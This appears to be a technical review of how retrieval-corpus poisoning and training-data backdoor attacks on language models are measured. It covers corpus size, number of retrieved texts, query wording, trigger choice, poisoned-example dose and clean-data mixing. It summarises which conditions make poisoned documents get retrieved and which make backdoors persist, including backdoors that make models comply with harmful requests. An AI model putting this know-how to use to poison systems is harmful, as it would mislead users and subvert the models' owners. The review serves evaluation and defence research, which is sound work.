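A poisoned document competes with the genuine documents in the corpus for one of the k places in the model's prompt. The attacker controls the wording of the poisoned document but usually has no influence over the genuine ones. The same poisoned document can therefore reach the model for nearly every question with one corpus and almost none with another, so a success rate measured on Wikipedia may be a poor predictor of the rate on a company's product manuals.

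### How many genuine documents score higher

The retriever picks a poisoned document if fewer than k genuine documents score higher for the question. Suppose that each genuine document has the same small probability p of scoring higher, independently of the others. In a corpus of N documents, an average of λ = N × p will score higher. The chance that fewer than k do is very close to

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + …), with k terms in the brackets

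Let p be one in a million and k be 5. With 1 million documents, λ is 1, the five terms add up to 2.708, and the retriever returns the poisoned document with probability 0.368 × 2.708, or about 99.6%. With 8.8 million documents, roughly the size of MS MARCO, λ is 8.8 and the probability is about 6%. With 21 million, it is less than one in 100,000. This probability is also very sensitive to k. With 8.8 million documents, raising k from 5 to 10 increases it from 6% to 61%.

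The success rate of a poisoning attack can change with the corpus that receives the documents. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, each opening with a copy of the question, and got the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions in a corpus of 2.7 million texts. In a Wikipedia collection of 21 million texts, the rate for the same questions was 95%. For questions from MS MARCO, the rate was 91% in its own corpus of 8.8 million web texts and 94% in the larger Wikipedia collection. The poisoned share of the five retrieved texts also rose, from 89% to 95%. MS MARCO's texts come from a search engine, so they probably match its questions more closely than Wikipedia's texts do.

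The simple model is wrong because p depends on the poisoned text and differs between genuine documents. A poisoned text that repeats the question word for word outscores nearly every genuine document, so p is far smaller than one in a million. Adding a million cooking recipes to the corpus would hardly affect an attack on a question about OpenAI, because none of them would be close to the question. The attack's success depends on how many genuine documents are.

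Suppose that two genuine documents outscore the poisoned one for half of the questions, and 20 outscore it for the other half. With k = 5, the retrieval rate is 50%. Doubling the corpus with similar material raises the two counts to 4 and 40, but the rate stays at 50%. Tripling the original corpus raises them to 6 and 60, and the rate drops to zero. Adding unrelated documents does not change the rate, however many are added.

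*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tests the effect of corpus size fairly directly, because most of its larger corpora combine the same 361,000 passages with a growing sample of Wikipedia. The poisoned text reached the top ten results for 86.4% of questions in a smaller corpus of 100,000 passages and 74.2% in one of 21 million. If every passage had the same chance of outscoring the poisoned text, the 86.4% rate would imply a rate of practically zero in a corpus 210 times as large. The share of answers that the attack changed fell by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for retrieval. Genuine passages in the larger corpus may have influenced the model even when the poisoned one was in its prompt.

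### One attack on four corpora

Comparisons between existing corpora are harder to interpret, because the subject and the questions change along with the size. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that try to get a single passage retrieved for as many questions as possible. One of them, HotFlip, uses the retriever's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, one at a time. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one HotFlip passage reached the top five.

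| Corpus | Documents | One passage | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) | 3,600 | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 25,000 | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,000 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,680,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

With one poisoned passage, the attack success rate falls as the corpus grows. But with 50 passages, the attack succeeded more often on FiQA than on SciDocs, which is less than half the size. SciDocs should also have been easier to attack, because Wang and colleagues had no separate training questions for it and developed the passages on the test questions. They ran HotFlip for a tenth of the usual number of steps, so a longer search might raise all of these rates.

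NFCorpus was by far the easiest corpus to attack, even though it has an average of 38.2 relevant documents per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions. Counting relevant documents therefore doesn't show how many outscore the poison. NFCorpus's questions are also short and all about health, so their embeddings are probably close enough together that one passage can be near many of them.

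Passages made for one corpus rarely worked in another. Wang and colleagues developed an attack that needs no access to the retriever's internals. Fifty of its passages made for one corpus reached the top 20 results in another for at most 1.8% of questions.

### A security forum and an encyclopaedia

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran the same attacks on two corpora of similar size: 67,941 documents from the security forum Security Stack Exchange and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each attack plants two documents. One contains harmful instructions, such as how to get around a company's login system, and the other connects ordinary security topics to it.

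Thornton counts an attack as successful only if both documents appear among the top k for the target question (*co-retrieval*) and the retriever returns them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions (*stealth*). Thornton tried three kinds of attack three times each on both corpora, with k = 10.

| Corpus | Co-retrieval | Stealth | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum | 4 of 9 (44%) | 6 of 9 (67%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
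| FEVER | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |

An encyclopaedia has few articles on login systems, so the poisoned pair had almost no competition for the target question, but it also turned up for 50% to 70% of the harmless questions and failed the stealth test. On the forum, genuine posts about security kept the pair out of most harmless searches, but often out of the target search too. The login attack passed the stealth test in all three trials but never achieved co-retrieval, while an attack on databases did the reverse.

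The encyclopaedia looks safer than the forum only because the definition of success includes stealth. By co-retrieval alone, it was more than twice as vulnerable. A poisoned document that appears in too many searches is a problem for the attacker only if somebody notices and removes it, so an attacker who needs one wrong answer soon would prefer the encyclopaedia, even though Thornton describes the FEVER corpus as a defence in itself. The contrast in co-retrieval and stealth is much better evidence of an effect than the overall rates of 11% and 0%, which differ by a single trial.

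Thornton repeated the FEVER test with 25 attacks and again found 100% co-retrieval and no stealth. But this test used a sample of 2,000 articles, which removes about 98% of the possible competitors. One would expect high retrieval for both target and harmless questions from such a small sample, so the repeat adds little to the evidence about the full corpus.

The change of corpus also affects Thornton's main result, which concerns a defence that scores matching keywords as well as comparing embeddings. In 50 attacks on the full forum with k = 5, this defence reduced co-retrieval from 38% to 0%. (The paper gives two different stealth rates for the embedding-only test, 62% and 48%.) Thornton then optimised documents for both embeddings and keywords. All 25 trials achieved co-retrieval, and 20% to 44% also met the stealth condition, depending on the weight given to keywords. But this test used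 only 2,000 forum documents, so the attack may have overcome the defence because it was better, because the poisoned documents competed with fewer others, or both.

A small test on 156,777 documents from a security company is similarly ambiguous. The retriever returned documents written for other corpora in 0 of 3 cases, and documents optimised with the company system's own encoder in 3 of 3. Both the encoder and the corpus differed, so the test can't show which of them explains the first result.

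These are all retrieval rates. When Thornton put the poisoned pair directly into the prompts of five language models, the models gave usable attack instructions in 7 to 14 of 15 cases.

### How the question is worded

The wording of a question changes its distance from both the poisoned document and the genuine ones. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on ProDVa, which designs proteins from text descriptions. ProDVa searches 712,248 records, each pairing a description with a protein, and builds the new protein partly from fragments of the 16 best matches. They added records containing a harmless protein segment and measured *capture*, meaning how often one of these records reached the top 16 across 100 requests.

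The benchmark's requests and the descriptions in the corpus follow the same fixed template, with labelled fields for details such as the protein's function. Koilakos and colleagues also rewrote each request in ordinary language.

| Inserted records | Templated requests | Free-text requests |
|---|---|---|
| One per request, closely restating it | 58% | 97% |
| 1,500 general records, written before the requests were known | 14% | 60% |

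Genuine records were more similar to the templated requests because they shared the template. An inserted record has to score higher than the 16th-best genuine record, which had an average similarity of 0.93 to a templated request and 0.83 to a free-text one. A tester who used only the benchmark's wording would therefore have reported the lower rates, although people who type ordinary sentences are more exposed.

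When the inserted record paraphrased a templated request, capture fell from 58% to 21%. A record with an unrelated description was never retrieved in 100 requests, so the effect comes from matching the request rather than from adding a record. Koilakos and colleagues also removed genuine records at random and found that capture rose steadily as the corpus shrank. This isolates the effect of corpus size better than comparing different corpora, because the subject and the requests stay the same.

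In the free-text test with one record per request, 21% of the captured requests produced a protein with the inserted segment, or about 20% of all requests (0.97 × 0.21). For templated requests, the overall rate was about 11% (0.58 × 0.19). The segment never appeared without an inserted record, so there is no baseline rate to subtract.

### What the attacker knows of the question

Attackers rarely know exactly what a user will type. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of each question appeared in the poisoned documents. They added five poisoned documents per question to two small corpora, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus. They measured *target exposure*, the share of questions for which at least one of the five reached the top ten results. The retriever combined keyword matching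 with an older statistical measure of similarity in meaning.

On 162 long SciFact questions, documents that contained two randomly chosen words from the question, on average 20% of its usable words, had a target exposure of 39.5%. With four words, on average 40%, target exposure rose to 89.5%. An attacker who guesses less than half of a question's usable words could therefore get a document retrieved most of the time.

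Two words also gave 84.8% exposure on NFCorpus, but its questions have only 2.5 usable words on average, and for 57.6% of them two words were the whole question. The result therefore doesn't show that these questions are easier to attack with partial knowledge. A paper that reports only the number of words the attacker knew omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the result. These corpora are also small, and the same two words might not be enough to get a document retrieved from a collection of millions.

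Paraphrasing users' questions tests the same weakness. When Zou and colleagues planted the texts and then had GPT-4 reword the questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 99% to 93% even though the retriever still returned all the poisoned texts, so that drop must have occurred after retrieval.

An attacker who expects users to reword questions can prepare for it. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave attacks five paraphrases of each question and tested them on five others. The version of PoisonedRAG that copies the question succeeded 73% of the time on the new paraphrases, compared with 74% on the original wording.

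### How many poisoned documents the model reads

By default, Zou and colleagues inject five poisoned texts per question and retrieve five texts (k = 5), so the attack can take up all the retrieved context. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the 5 retrieved texts were poisoned. The 97% success rate therefore mostly measures how the model answers when almost all the retrieved texts support the false answer.

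Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed only one poisoned text per question. The retriever still retrieved PoisonedRAG's text for 99% of the Natural Questions queries, but the attack success rate was only 52% to 69% across four OpenAI models. Both papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which the success rate was 92% with five poisoned texts and 54% with one. Nearly all of this drop occurs because the model receives four genuine texts alongside the poisoned one.

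How much those four texts help depends on the corpus. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the top five genuine texts for 50 of the questions and found that most questions had fewer than three relevant texts. For those questions, five poisoned texts would outnumber the relevant genuine ones. A corpus that repeats each fact in dozens of places would have more relevant genuine texts to counter the poisoned ones.

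Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one text, but that text claims the correct answer is out of date. It succeeded on 85% to 97% of the same questions. Because the text disputes the genuine ones, it depends less on outnumbering them, which probably explains why CorruptRAG's success rate hardly changed when they raised k from 5 to 30. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell once k exceeded the number of poisoned texts, because every additional text retrieved was genuine.

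Raising k can help retrieve poisoned documents and still lower the attack's success rate, as in the Phantom tests. The gain in retrieval may matter more for a single poisoned document in a crowded corpus, but raising k can't improve retrieval of five documents that the retriever already returns every time. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) also predicts that extra genuine documents will dilute five poisoned ones, although its experiment measures a detector rather than the attack. Reading more documents also made the detector raise more false alarms, with its false positive rate rising from 13% at k = 5 to 85% at k = 20.

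Some papers measure only whether the poisoned documents are retrieved, not how they affect the model's answer. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) defines its attack success rate as the share of questions with at least one poisoned document in the top 20. By that definition, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeds on 99% of Natural Questions queries, even at k = 5, although the model often ignores the text.

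Testers also have to decide whether to plant the documents for all questions at once. Sung and colleagues first tested each question with only its own five poisoned documents planted, about 0.1% of the corpus. When they planted the documents for every question together, poisoned documents made up 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus. With one of their retrievers on NFCorpus, target exposure was then 80.5%, but 96.6% of questions had some poisoned document in the top ten, often one meant for a different question. The choice makes little difference in a corpus of millions, but in a small corpus the two setups test different conditions.

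### Length and the retriever's training

When poisoned passages have to match many questions at once, longer ones are retrieved more often. In a test by Wang and colleagues on NFCorpus, 50 passages reached the top 20 for 17.8% of questions when each was 10 tokens long, 20.5% at 20 tokens, and 44.3% at 50 tokens. But Zou and colleagues found that the length of the false statement made little difference to PoisonedRAG, which already gets its text retrieved by including a copy of the question.

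Copying the question into the poisoned text also works on most retrievers. On MS MARCO, the corpus Contriever-MSMARCO was trained on, 91% of the texts it retrieved were poisoned, compared with 89% for the original Contriever. The attack success rate nevertheless fell from 91% with the original to 83% with Contriever-MSMARCO. Perhaps the trained retriever chose better genuine texts for the remaining places, but the drop is only eight answers out of 100. On Natural Questions, which Contriever-MSMARCO had not trained on, the success rate was almost the same, at 96% compared with 97% for the original.

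Optimised strings are much less robust to a change of retriever. HotFlip's 50 passages reached the top 20 for 71.2% of NFCorpus questions on the retriever they were made for, but for none on three others. Phantom's strings also lost most of their effect on a different retriever. Optimised strings are also sensitive to the similarity measure. When Zou and colleagues optimised texts for MS MARCO using the retriever's internals, poisoned texts made up 94% of those retrieved with the dot product and 76% of those retrieved with cosine similarity. For texts that copied the question, the poisoned share rose slightly with cosine similarity, from 89% to 93%.

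### Rival attackers

Nearly all published attack success rates are for a single attacker. Several attackers may target a question worth attacking, such as which of two products is better, each with a different false answer. Chen and colleagues had two to seven attacks compete over the same questions from Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the target model. They swapped the false answers between the attackers so that no attack benefited from a more believable one.

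| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised for the retriever | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, copying the question | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |

GASLITE and the optimised version of PoisonedRAG are three points apart when each attack runs alone and 46 points apart when attacks compete. AdvDecoding trails the copying version of PoisonedRAG by 25 points when each runs alone, but beats it when there are rivals. Most of the difference comes from retrieval, where GASLITE's texts kept nearly all of their places in the results and both versions of PoisonedRAG lost most of theirs. In the simple model, a rival's texts are additional documents that score higher, and all of them are very close to the question.

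Part of the fall in success rate comes from how success is measured. If four equally good attackers compete and the system always gives one of their false answers, each succeeds only a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues' figures are therefore useful for ranking attacks, but a rate of 8% doesn't mean the system has become safer. A user still gets a false answer if any attacker wins, and an operator would want to know how often that happens.

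### What a paper has to disclose

To reuse an attack success rate, a reader needs to know the corpus's name and date and how its makers split it into texts. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the 21-million-text collection all draw on Wikipedia, but they differ eightfold in the number of texts. The largest consists of 100-word pieces. Poisoned documents can therefore face very different amounts of competition in corpora that are all described as "millions of documents." If a test uses a sample of the corpus, the paper should give the sample's size beside the rate.

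Papers need to report k and the number of poisoned texts per question and in total, and say whether the tester planted all the texts at once. They should also describe where the questions came from, how much of their wording the attacker knew, and whether they share a template with the corpus. They should name the retriever and its similarity measure, and describe any further training it received. If an attack must be stealthy to count as a success, readers need separate rates for retrieval and stealth, and the threshold used.

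The most useful addition would be the similarity scores of the top k genuine texts for each test question, which the system calculates anyway. Anyone with the same encoder could then score a new poisoned text against the questions and check whether it would have been retrieved, without needing the corpus. A company could compute the same scores for its own documents and questions. If its kth genuine text typically scores 0.83, compared with 0.93 in the published test, its system would probably retrieve poisoned texts more often than the published rate.

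## Choosing the trigger, dose and clean data in training-data poisoning

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, and its effect depends on the trigger, the number of poisoned examples the model saw (the *dose*) and the clean data mixed with them. To measure this effect, a tester has to compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, or train a second model without the poison. By contrast, a poisoned document in a search system affects an answer only while it is in the model's prompt, so a tester can remove it and ask again.

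### Four rates for one backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains the usual measurements with a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest a wrong answer, and the model learns to ignore it. An attacker puts a made-up phrase in front of some training questions and changes their answers to match the user's suggestion. If the attack works, the model follows the wrong suggestion on nearly 100% of test questions with the phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before.

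The first figure is hard to interpret without the second, because a model that agreed with every user would also score 100% on questions with the phrase, even though the phrase had no effect.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds a third rate, for near-miss triggers that resemble the real one. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. One of the resulting models complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger, 7% with a near miss and 0% with neither.

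The fourth measurement is ordinary performance, which should be compared with that of a model given the same training without poison, not with that of the original model. The poisoned model answered 75% of easy science questions correctly, down from 95% before the training. The model trained without poison scored only 50%, so the training itself probably caused the loss.

Papers often call the second rate "clean accuracy" but define it in different ways. In the capital cities example, it is the share of correct answers. Souly and colleagues define it as the share of trigger-free prompts that don't produce the planted behaviour. A model that refused everything would score 100% by that definition. Their poisoned model scored 100% but refused 39% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for the clean comparison model.

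Even a low rate of misbehaviour without the trigger can matter, because most prompts don't contain it. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000 and works 95% of the time, while the model misbehaves on 0.1% of all other prompts. In 100,000 prompts, the trigger would cause about one case of misbehaviour, and about 100 would occur without it. The model's owner could find the behaviour without knowing the trigger. A tester who tried only 300 prompts without the trigger would have a 74% chance of seeing no cases.

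The rates with and without the trigger must also allow the same number of attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plots a best-of-32 rate for prompts with the trigger, but gives the rate without it as a share of single answers, at most 0.06%. If the answers are independent, that corresponds to a best-of-32 rate of at most about 2%, which is still low but is the right figure to compare with the plotted rates.

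### One count, two shares

A paper can state the dose as a number of poisoned documents or as a share of the training data. For example, 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. If an attack needed a fixed share of 0.0035%, the attacker would need about 5,400 such documents to poison the larger model.

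Researchers usually assumed that an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

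The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For this result, Souly and colleagues measured *perplexity*, not an attack success rate. Perplexity is high when a text is unpredictable to a language model. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the output by more than 50, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase exceeded 200. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 test prompts led the model to write gibberish.

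"Near-constant" is also imprecise, because the three doses show only that the necessary number lies between 100 and 250. The largest model could therefore need up to two and a half times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, still far below the 22-fold increase a fixed share would require. The models also learned the behaviour after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text, but the 600-million and 2-billion models gave similar results when trained on half or twice the usual amount.

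Souly and colleagues tried two other objectives, mostly on existing models:

| Objective | Target and training stage | Clean data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Four sizes of model, from scratch | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 documents failed, 250 worked |
| Switch from English to German | Pythia 6.9B, resumed halfway through its original training | Poisoned share of 0.1% to 5% | Success followed the count |
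| Switch from English to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Over 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples |
| Comply with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Success mostly followed the count |

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For Llama, they fitted a formula to the success rate with β poisoned examples in a set of n:

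success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one only summarizes their results within the range they tested.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The success rate also varies with the attacker's objective. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, attempts to make models insert one fixed name succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for names from a whole category. Longer target outputs were also harder to plant.

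### Four objectives after safety training

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack on models that had only learned to continue text. Companies train such models further before releasing them, which may remove the behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested this for four attack objectives in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

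| Objective | Trigger | Measure | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity over 100 | Up to 100% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt in the answer | More leaked than with a handwritten attack, on models above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that Llama Guard 2 marks as unsafe | No consistent increase |
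| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Share of comparisons in which the model finds the attacker's answer more likely | Consistent increase |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that three of the four attacks persist, by which they mean that the poisoned model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. The four attacks are measured too differently to be ranked by strength. The last attack has no trigger, so it can only be compared with an unpoisoned model.

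The third attack failed as measured by Llama Guard 2, but the poison still changed the models' behaviour. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the models often produced incoherent text, which Llama Guard 2 doesn't flag as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model poisoned with the same dose might give one.

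Zhang and colleagues also lowered the dose for the gibberish attack and found that it persisted at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens. That is about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. As a share of training data, it is lower than the dose for Souly and colleagues' smallest model and about six times the dose for their largest. Because all of Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on 100 billion tokens, their experiment can't show whether the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data matters. Neither study tested whether 250 documents would still be enough after safety training.

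### When clean data makes weak poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthens the poison. Researchers who thought the poison's effect depended on its share of the training data had expected extra clean data to weaken it, and those who thought it depended on the number of poisoned examples had expected no change.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers and no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from such data if both started out as the same model. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the 5,000 examples never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 number lists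 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists added to the training data, the trained copy answered in German for 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

More training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean data gave at most 4.0%.

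The effect also appeared in experiments that didn't use number lists:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Poison alone | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, learned from old bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Harmful or hostile answers, learned from examples of cheating on tasks | An instruction to pass the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
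| Reading other digits as a 7, in an image classifier | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

In the third row, the training set stayed at 970 examples, so the higher rate came from about 194 poisoned examples and the lower one from all 970. Both figures are the highest rates reached during training, so they are probably somewhat higher than the final rates. The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time, so 15.7% is a real but modest increase. An instruction that only resembled the trigger produced a rate of 9.5%.

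Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. The name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model could learn to associate German with either one. It tends to learn the association with the task, because the task makes up much more of each example. An ordinary question contains the name but no number task, so the model answers in English. When the training data also includes clean number lists without the name, only the name reliably predicts German, so the model learns that association instead.

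They express this with a formula for the share L of the behaviour that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constant a represents how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task, and c represents how hard it is to make it link the behaviour to the trigger. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. At these values, L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples and the same matching clean data, L is 25%.

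The formula fits several experiments. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. In the experiment on cheating, replacing the matching clean data with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing it with maths problems lowered it to 6.0%, about the same as for poison alone. But the formula can't explain why Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

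### What "more clean data" can mean

These findings don't contradict the near-constant count. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests, every poisoned example had a clean counterpart in which a harmful request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. The experiments therefore already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Only the amount of harmless instruction data varied, and it made little difference.

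Clean data can also weaken poison. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment without a trigger in which taking a quarter of the data from a clean source almost eliminated the effect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which is unrelated to the Phantom attack on retrieval, reports that success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In its example, 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. On its own, this comparison could also mean that the effect had already leveled off at 2,000 poisoned examples.

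Adding clean data weakens the poison in some mixtures but not in others. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger can teach the model to link the planted behaviour to the trigger. If the behaviour has no trigger, the same examples teach the model not to show it.

The two usual ways of drawing a dose curve also measure different things. One keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed and adds clean ones. The other keeps the size of the training set fixed, so each added poisoned example replaces a clean one. In a fixed set of 30,000 examples, Clarke and colleagues found no German answers without poison, 58.7% at a poisoned share of 30%, and none again when all the examples were poisoned. Testing only the fully poisoned set, where one might expect the strongest effect, would have made the data look harmless. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on models that reason step by step,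 success rose from 0% to over 80% as the poisoned share rose from 0% to 2%, but that range doesn't show whether success falls at higher shares.

Most of Clarke and colleagues' evidence comes from two small models and one name, and they didn't test training from scratch. Their results show that a test on poisoned data alone can miss a backdoor, but not how often this happens in real training sets.

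### A dose curve for grammatical errors

The same problems arise when the poisoned model is a retriever. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammatical errors as the trigger. They inserted errors into some of the questions and matching passages used to train the retriever DPR, so that it learned to match questions containing errors with passages containing errors. They also inserted errors into 10,000 of the 21 million passages in its search corpus. The attack succeeds if a question with errors retrieves at least one of these passages.

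When between 5% and 50% of the training data was poisoned, the success rate generally rose with the dose and was highest at 50%, but it did not rise between 15% and 30%. A tester who compared only those two doses might conclude that the dose doesn't matter. The lack of a rise may be due to chance, because success rates in *PoisonForge* varied between random selections of the data with a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points. Several training runs at each dose would show whether it was.

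The other passages in the training data mattered far more. A retriever learns by comparing the right passage for a question with wrong ones. Some wrong passages belong to other questions in the same training batch, and some are "hard" ones that share words with the question but don't answer it. The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top five on one set of questions, with 20% of the training data poisoned each time.

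| Wrong passages used in training | Questions with errors | Correct questions |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 127 from the batch, without poisoned ones | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| 63 from the batch and 64 hard ones | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| 63 from the batch, without poisoned ones, and 64 hard ones | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| 128 hard ones | 59.9% | 14.5% |

With the same dose, the success rate ranges from 3.5% to 59.9%, depending on which negative passages are used to train the retriever. Negatives drawn from the batch may contain planted errors, and training then teaches the retriever to keep two texts with errors apart, which works against the attack. This happens less with hard negatives, because they are mostly clean. The people who train the retriever choose the negatives, so the attacker doesn't control this factor.

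In the last column, the strongest attack also brings up planted passages for 14.5% of questions without errors, so the retriever's owner would be more likely to notice it. After subtracting that column, the last two rows are nearly equal, at 43 and 45 points. The main tables give no rate for an unpoisoned retriever on questions with errors, although it might also occasionally match those questions to passages with errors.

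"Grammatical errors" is also a broad trigger. When Long and colleagues used one type of error at a time, the success rate was 20.4% for wrong verb forms and 2.2% for wrong prepositions. The overall rate therefore depends on which mistakes the test questions contain, and real users may make different ones.

### Rare words, ordinary words and long phrases

Most attackers use a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. A rare word seldom sets off the behaviour by accident, but an ordinary one looks less suspicious. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) compared several triggers. When the trigger was "here", the behaviour often appeared in prompts that didn't contain the word. A long, odd phrase rarely caused this problem but sometimes worked less well as a trigger. Short, rare triggers gave the best balance. This attack edits the model's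 weights directly, so the results may differ for poisoned training data.

Of the nine phrases in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the long ones that look like formatting or instructions worked 94% to 95% of the time, and the behaviour appeared without them in 0% to 18% of cases. Both papers found that long triggers cause few false alarms, but they disagree on whether length reduces success. The short medical phrases were rare in ordinary text, but the behaviour still often appeared without them, so rarity alone didn't prevent false alarms.

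A trigger's meaning may matter less. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) planted a smoking-related target in a model that handles both text and images. The success rate was 66.8% with the trigger "tobacco", 65.1% with "cool" and 66.2% with "pillow", and the target never appeared without the trigger. These results, from one target on one model, give no sign that the trigger has to be related to the planted behaviour.

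Comparing kinds of trigger requires several triggers of each kind. *GREAT* (2025), a study of poisoned preference data, trained several models with different natural phrases for its single-phrase baseline and averaged the results. Its many-phrase baseline used 100 phrases when 1% of the data was poisoned and 2,000 when 10% was. The number of phrases rose twentyfold while the dose rose tenfold, so each phrase had half as many examples at the higher dose. A difference in results between the two doses therefore can't be attributed to the dose alone.

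The dose needed can depend on whether the attack uses a trigger. In the reinforcement learning study, planting a behaviour with a trigger in Qwen3-8B took 40 to 45 poisoned examples, but it took about 3,000 to get the same behaviour at a similar rate on all prompts.

### Data order and later training

Attackers can rarely control when a model sees their poisoned examples during training, but testers have to choose. Souly and colleagues found that mixing the examples evenly into the fine-tuning data worked best. When all the poison came first, later clean data mostly removed the behaviour. When it came last, 100 examples were enough for the attack to work, but 20 were not. Poison at the end had little effect if the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it often does in practice.

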